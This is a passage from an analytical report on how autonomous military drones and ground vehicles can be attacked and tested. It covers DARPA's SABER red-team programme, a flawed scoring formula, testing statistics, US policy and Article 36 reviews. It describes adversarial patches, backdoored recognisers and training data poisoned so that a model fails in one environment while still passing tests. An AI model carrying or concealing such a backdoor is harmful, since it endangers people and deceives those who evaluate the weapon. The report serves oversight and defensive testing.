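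A self-destruct channel makes capture less likely, but the enemy might trigger even a well-protected one. Suppose an owner flies 100 drones and the enemy would capture five intact if they had no such channel. The channel would prevent four of these captures, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy learns to trigger it across the fleet and destroys all 100 drones. On average, the enemy would destroy one drone through the channel, and the channel would prevent four captures. On this basis, it is worth having if each capture would do more than a quarter as much harm as losing a drone. A captured drone that reveals the fleet's recogniser could easily do more harm than that.

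A radio command to self-destruct may also fail when the owner needs it, because the enemy can jam it. A timer or crash sensor can trigger destruction without a radio, which leaves the enemy no channel to misuse. The drone can erase its keys and model instead of exploding, since a charge that fails to explode can injure whoever finds it. Interference that forces the drone down would still trigger the erasure.

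### Is it safer without a radio link?

An enemy can't upload malware to a drone in flight if the drone has no receiver. Scharre nevertheless thinks that removing the communications link for fear of hacking "would be a strange choice". Malware can still enter during maintenance, for example from a USB stick, and the owner then can't recall the drone or regain control. Removing the link therefore makes a successful attack less likely but allows it to do more damage.

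Giving up the ability to recall a weapon is much less risky for a short flight at a known target than for a long search, because there is less time for a reason to call off the attack to arise. Scharre compares the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. If such a reason arises on average once in every 100 hours of flight, the chance that it arises during a flight is less than 0.1 per cent for the HARM and about 2.5 per cent for the Harpy.

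A drone can also have a limited link, rather than a full one or none. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that someone who hacks a highly autonomous vehicle doesn't have to learn to fly it, because changing its high-level instructions is enough. The owner could therefore load the search area and target list before launch and build a receiver that accepts only commands that restrict the drone, such as "hold fire", "return" or "search a smaller area". An attacker with a stolen key could ruin the mission but couldn't redirect the drone at its own side. The drawback is that the owner couldn't give it a new target in flight.

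Such a link is also easier to protect from jamming, because short messages can go out slowly, with more energy in each bit. A stop command with a counter and a 128-bit tag needs about 200 bits, which takes two seconds at 100 bits per second. A 20-kilobyte photograph would take 27 minutes at that rate. So an owner may be able to recall a drone even when the link is far too slow for a person to inspect its targets.

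### A person who sees the same false picture

In mid-October 2026, four of DARPA's ground vehicles hunted simulated enemies at Fort Knox, Kentucky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a human operator had to approve every shot.

Approval helps most when the operator has information that the machine lacks or has ignored. Scharre describes an American crew over Serbia in 1999 guiding a missile towards coordinates that headquarters had supplied for a radar. Seconds before impact, the missile's infrared camera showed what looked like a church, and the crew steered the missile into an empty field. They could catch the error because the camera's picture didn't depend on the coordinates.

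An operator gets no such warning if both sources are false in the same way. Suppose false signals have shifted the drone's calculated position by 600 metres. The operator sees a real lorry on the video and a map that wrongly places it inside the search area, and approves the attack. A second operator looking at the same screen would probably approve it too.

An operator's ability to catch interference depends partly on what the screen shows. If a patch or backdoor makes the recogniser label a friendly lorry as a tank, an operator who sees the original video may notice the error, but one who sees only a symbol marked "tank, 97 per cent" may not. A good plywood decoy could fool both the operator and the recogniser. To catch a false position, the operator needs a separate source, such as a recent aerial photograph to compare with the video.

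Operators may also misunderstand what the machine is about to do. According to Scharre, the battery in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 had detected a missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and an operator brought the system from standby to "ready". Because the system was in automatic firing mode, this was effectively an order to fire. The operator either didn't know about the mode or had forgotten it. Still, Scharre credits the Patriot crews with stopping their systems before one mistake led to many more.

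Approval also takes time. If 100 drones find targets at once and each decision takes 20 seconds, one operator needs 33 minutes. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, leaves the operator less to watch for. Its software automatically marks the space around friendly aircraft as off limits, and a person then checks each target before the system fires. False tracking data could weaken both protections.

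### One flaw in a hundred drones

Scharre worries most that identical autonomous weapons can all fail in the same way at once. Eight F-22 fighters, for example, suffered a total computer failure with no enemy involved when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment.

In one hypothetical fleet of 100 drones, each drone has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission. In a second fleet of the same size, the drones are perfect except for a flaw they all share, which an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting.

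| | Separate failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 drone | 1 drone |
| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than five | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

The second fleet would look better in most exercises because it usually loses nothing. But the one day it fails could decide a battle, especially if the drones attack their own side instead of crashing, and the enemy can choose that day. An enemy who finds a flaw in a captured drone may wait months to use it, so a long run of successful missions is weak evidence that no flaw exists.

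The owner can reduce the chance of losing every drone at once by using two different designs. With 50 drones of each, and a separate 1 per cent chance that the enemy exploits each design's flaw, the average loss is one drone, the same as with 100 drones of one design. The chance of losing all 100 falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of losing at least 50 rises from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent. The benefit shrinks if both designs were trained on the same data, or if they use the same type of satellite receiver and the enemy can feed it false signals.

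Launching the drones in ten waves of ten also helps, provided the owner can see what happened to one wave before sending the next. If a flaw appears in the first wave, the owner loses ten drones instead of 100. This requires no radio link to the drones, but it gives up the advantage of attacking with all of them at once, and an enemy could let the first few waves through and interfere only with later ones.

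The drones can also share a flaw in their monitor or fallback behaviour. If all 100 drones land when they lose their link, one powerful jammer could bring down every drone within its range, even if every monitor worked as designed. Giving the drones different fallbacks would prevent this, but operators would then find it harder to predict where a drone that lost contact would go.

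## How is resistance to attack tested, and what do the rules require?

Suppose the imaginary drone flies 300 test missions and never attacks the wrong target. Its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it would attack the wrong target in fewer than about 1 per cent of similar missions. But in a war the enemy helps to choose the conditions, and will look for ones the tests left out.

A more useful test is to give a red team the time and money to make the drone fail. DARPA has begun to test learned military systems this way in the field, but no results appear to be public. US policy requires autonomous weapons to resist interference, and international law requires many states to review new weapons, but neither sets a measurable standard of robustness.

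### What 300 flawless missions prove

If the drone fails on any one mission with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* missions without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The owner wants the largest *p* that would still produce a flawless run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 300 flawless missions, this gives an upper limit of 0.99 per cent on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless missions, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in 300 missions raises the limit from 0.99 to about 1.6 per cent.

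The formula assumes that the missions are independent. If the drone flew all 300 missions on ten days, and each day's light and weather determine whether its recogniser works, the owner has run only ten independent trials and the limit rises to 26 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the formula applies only to conditions sampled in the same way as those in the trials. If the recogniser always fails on a paint pattern that appears in one test mission in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 missions never include it. An enemy who paints the pattern on every vehicle raises the failure rate from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent.

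The owner can test known attacks separately. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone's failure rate is below 1 per cent for each of 20 attacks at once, the owner would need about 600 missions per attack without a failure, or 12,000 in all. At 320 seconds each, about the length of the Karlskoga mission, that is more than 1,000 hours of flying. The result would apply only to those 20 attacks and one version of the model, so a unit that retrains its model every night would have to repeat the tests every day.

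A red team deliberately searches for failures. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but finding none shows only that a team with that particular knowledge, time and money didn't find any. The HACMS result was strong evidence because its red team knew the design so well.

Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that organisations should treat AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, which already has rules of engagement and practice in imitating realistic enemies. They add that AI systems differ in that they often contain bugs nobody can patch. A programmer can fix a parser that accepts an over-long field, but retraining KataGo to stop one adversary left it open to the next. A red team's report on a learned component may therefore remain a usable list of attacks for as long as the weapon is in service, which gives the weapon's owner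 a good reason to keep the report secret.

### SABER's premise

In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER, a two-year programme to build a model red team for military AI. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that armed forces were using these systems without knowing the risks. DARPA still described the problem this way on its programme page, *SABER*, in January 2026.

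The outdoor patch tests described earlier don't refute this, because no vehicle in them was carrying out a mission. The false navigation signals in Ukraine affect real missions, but they deceive satellite receivers, not learned components.

In the laboratory, researchers usually give themselves a copy of the model and complete control over its input. Under DARPA's solicitation for SABER, the red team would have neither, and would get no passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights before the attack. DARPA later wrote in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would vary the team's access between experiments, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. This should show how well secrecy protects a system in the field, which the RAND study could measure only on tiny photographs.

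SABER combines physical attacks, attacks on the AI model, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says researchers know many separate ways to attack AI but haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine them. For example, a cyberattack might obtain a model's weights, which the red team could use to design a better adversarial patch. Jamming might then cut off the human operator, leaving the drone to rely on the recogniser that the patch deceives.

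Bastian also complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. His slides mark eight places where an enemy could interfere, from the landscape where a unit collects training images to the feed that brings live images to the finished model. The solicitation gives an example of an attack that ordinary trials would miss. An enemy who gets into a data store could poison the training data so that the model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges.

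SABER's red team may use a cyberattack to alter the model that steers a vehicle, but it may not take over the steering directly or attack the computers from which the defenders command their vehicles. SABER therefore does not repeat HACMS, and a vehicle that withstood all the team's attacks could still be vulnerable to takeover through its command link. DARPA also excludes generative AI, so the programme won't test language-model planners like Scout AI's. SABER is not developing defences, although the red team will tell the defenders what it finds.

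### Two exercises

The programme has two nine-month exercises. Each includes four experiments, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months, and each experiment lasts at least a week. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the tools that contractors have developed in the other three.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
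| Its task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, heat sensor, GPS, lidar (laser ranging) and radar | Cameras and perhaps a heat sensor |
| The red team tries to reduce | Average speed | The share of missions that succeed |

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3,888,370 contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). It awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $4,699,075 the same month (HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million DARPA contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. The three contracts are worth up to about $12.6 million in total.

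If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise's four experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would start in March 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and it may never publish the most useful ones. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

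### How SABER keeps score

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

*R* = 1 / (θP·*P* + θT·*T* + θC·*C*).

*P* is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three weights θ add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. A higher *R* means a more effective red team.

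Suppose the weights are equal, *T* = 0.5, *C* = 0.3, and the baseline attack leaves the vehicle with 40 per cent of its performance, so *P* = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.4, and *R* is 2.5. DARPA wants *R* to be 10, 20 and then 40 per cent above the baseline in the later experiments. The last column shows how far *P* would have to fall for *R* to reach each target if the attack took as much time and money as before.

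| Experiment | Target | *R* | *P* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Baseline | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Second | 10% higher | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Third | 20% higher | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 40% higher | 3.5 | 0.06 |

The red team could also reach 3.5 without doing more damage, by cutting the combined time and cost by 43 per cent. This helps an attacker, who can then repeat the attack more often, but it means *R* alone doesn't show how well the vehicle held up.

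With equal weights, a useless attack can score higher than an effective one. An attack that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect has *P* = 1 and scores 3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline attack. One that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money scores only 1.5. DARPA can avoid this by giving performance more weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the useless attack scores 1.25, the baseline attack still scores 2.5, and the one that stops the vehicle completely scores 5.

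Bastian's slides define *P* for the drone as its mission failure rate under attack divided by its normal success rate. This doesn't work, because the red team's score then falls as its attacks get better. Suppose the drone normally succeeds in 90 per cent of missions and an attack cuts this to 36 per cent. It then fails in 64 per cent, so *P* is 64/90, or 0.71. If the attack makes every mission fail, *P* rises to 1.11. The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the correct definition, which is performance under attack divided by performance without attack. This value must lie between 0 and 1. In the example it is 36/90, or 0.4, and a perfect attack gives 0.

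The slides also describe 1/*R* as a proxy for the security risk of using the system. Since 1/*R* gets smaller as attacks improve, a low value must mean a high risk.

Neither exercise's measure distinguishes the kinds of failure that matter most for a weapon. A drone that crashes in a field lowers the success rate by the same amount as one that attacks its own side. A ground vehicle might drive to a place the enemy has chosen with almost no loss of average speed.

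Tests also need enough runs to give a precise result. If the drone succeeds in 8 of 20 attacked missions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. A week of flying may therefore be too short to tell a real 10 per cent improvement in *R* from luck.

### TORVICE

In 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles in a trial in Australia called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), part of their AUKUS defence partnership. The vehicles carried out military tasks while opposing teams attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation.

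The TORVICE trial was closer to combat than any of the patch tests, because the vehicles had missions to complete. But the three governments described attacks on radio links, sensors and navigation, which would also trouble a vehicle without learned software. The trial therefore doesn't contradict DARPA's premise that nobody had shown attacks on AI itself in operational settings. The governments announced the trial without giving success rates, so outsiders can't tell how many missions the vehicles completed or which attacks stopped them.

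### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is designed to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against something its commander did not mean to attack.

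The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Flying 300 missions on a range with no hostile interference would not meet that requirement. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or seek an operator's input. Designers must protect it against tampering and cyberattack to a degree that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised people. If the weapon uses AI, they must also make it resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

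The directive also leaves officials to decide how often a weapon may fail and against what kind of attacker, which a measurable standard would have to state. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and of metrics focused particularly on unauthorised interference. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of the weapon that isn't AI. For the AI, the directive calls for testable ways to apply the department's ethical principles, one of which requires the department to test a system's security throughout its life. Officials may have set numerical thresholds for particular weapons in secret.

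Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, differ substantially from those that applied to the approved version. If a recogniser changes every week, a single update might not be substantial enough to require a new review, even though 50 of them could produce a very different weapon.

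Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing. They include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had a job much like this. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they are not intended to operate autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If only a software setting keeps such a weapon under an operator's control, an enemy who changes the setting makes it an autonomous weapon that senior officials never reviewed.

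The directive binds the department's staff, but the government can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The order mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but it also calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce them if the new version shortened testing. The update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September and no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the department requires.

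In a memorandum of 28 September, Hegseth has since shortened approvals for systems that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the terms. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials will issue interim approvals when testing points to a low or manageable risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base every night. But the 10-day limit is barely longer than one SABER experiment, and trials that point to a low risk may not have included an enemy.

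### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Most states are parties to the treaty. The United States has not ratified it, but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies.

Article 36 binds the treaty's parties, but it prescribes no method of review and doesn't require a state to publish the outcome. It also doesn't mention cyberattacks or software that learns, so lawyers have to work out how the general rules apply. One of those rules forbids attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. Whether a drone meets that requirement may depend on whether anyone is interfering with it.

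Reviewers consider how a state expects to use the weapon. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the treaty, a state does not have to foresee every possible misuse. A thief who uses a stolen key to send a drone to a hospital has misused it, much as someone might misuse a stolen rifle. Jamming, false navigation signals and decoys are harder to exclude from a review, because they are ordinary conditions of modern war. Suppose 99 per cent of a drone's strikes hit a military target on a quiet range, but only 60 per cent do so under the jamming it will meet every day. A reviewer who considers only the first figure has not assessed the weapon as it will be used. The sounder reading of Article 36 is therefore that a review must cover foreseeable interference, but the treaty does not explicitly require this or set a minimum percentage.

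The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal weapons reviews extends them to weapons that a state modifies after the original review. New model weights can change what a drone attacks as much as a new sensor would, but if the weights are updated nightly, lawyers can't carry out a full review every night. A state could instead approve an update procedure that allows a new model into service if it recognises no new types of target and passes a fixed set of tests. A backdoored model would also pass those tests, so the procedure would need controls on the training data as well.

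If a weapon kept learning during its missions, the version that attacked would not be the one the lawyers reviewed. The owner can prevent this by freezing the weights before launch and having the weapon check their signature each time it starts.

### The UN text of 2026

The newest international text, from September 2026, comes from the United Nations expert group that agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States asked the group to draw up, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The text is therefore not a treaty, and states would still have to negotiate and ratify a new protocol before it bound any of them.

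The definition covers which weapons the text applies to, but not how well they must withstand attack. Under the drafts the group discussed in 2025, states would keep human judgement and control appropriate to the context, and would limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits could reduce the damage from interference, whatever its cause. But as with the runtime monitors described earlier, a limit on area works only if the weapon can correctly determine its location.

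In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that states developing these weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The principles are not binding, and a state could follow this one by considering the safeguards and deciding not to adopt them.

This neglect extends beyond the convention. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for Britain's foreign ministry, found that proposals for governing military AI rarely address what happens when an enemy disrupts it, because most researchers studying its strategic effects assume that the systems work.

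### What a measurable standard would need

A usable standard would specify an attacker, an outcome and a rate. For the imaginary drone, it might require that a red team with a copy of the model, $1 million and 30 days to prepare cannot make it attack outside its search area in more than 1 per cent of missions. The team would practise first and choose its best attack, and the drone would then have to fly about 300 missions against that attack without once attacking outside its area.

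The calculation is the same as for 300 ordinary trials, but an opponent has chosen the conditions, so the result is stronger evidence that the system can resist attack. It would still apply only to attackers no more capable than the red team. SABER already records the time and money spent on each attack, but its targets apply to the red team, and it sets no pass mark for the vehicle.

Such a standard would also go out of date. Bastian's long-term aim for SABER is a software agent that recommends which attacks to use against a given system. If tools like that become common, $1 million will buy a much stronger attack in a few years than it does now, and a drone that passed in 2026 would need to be retested.
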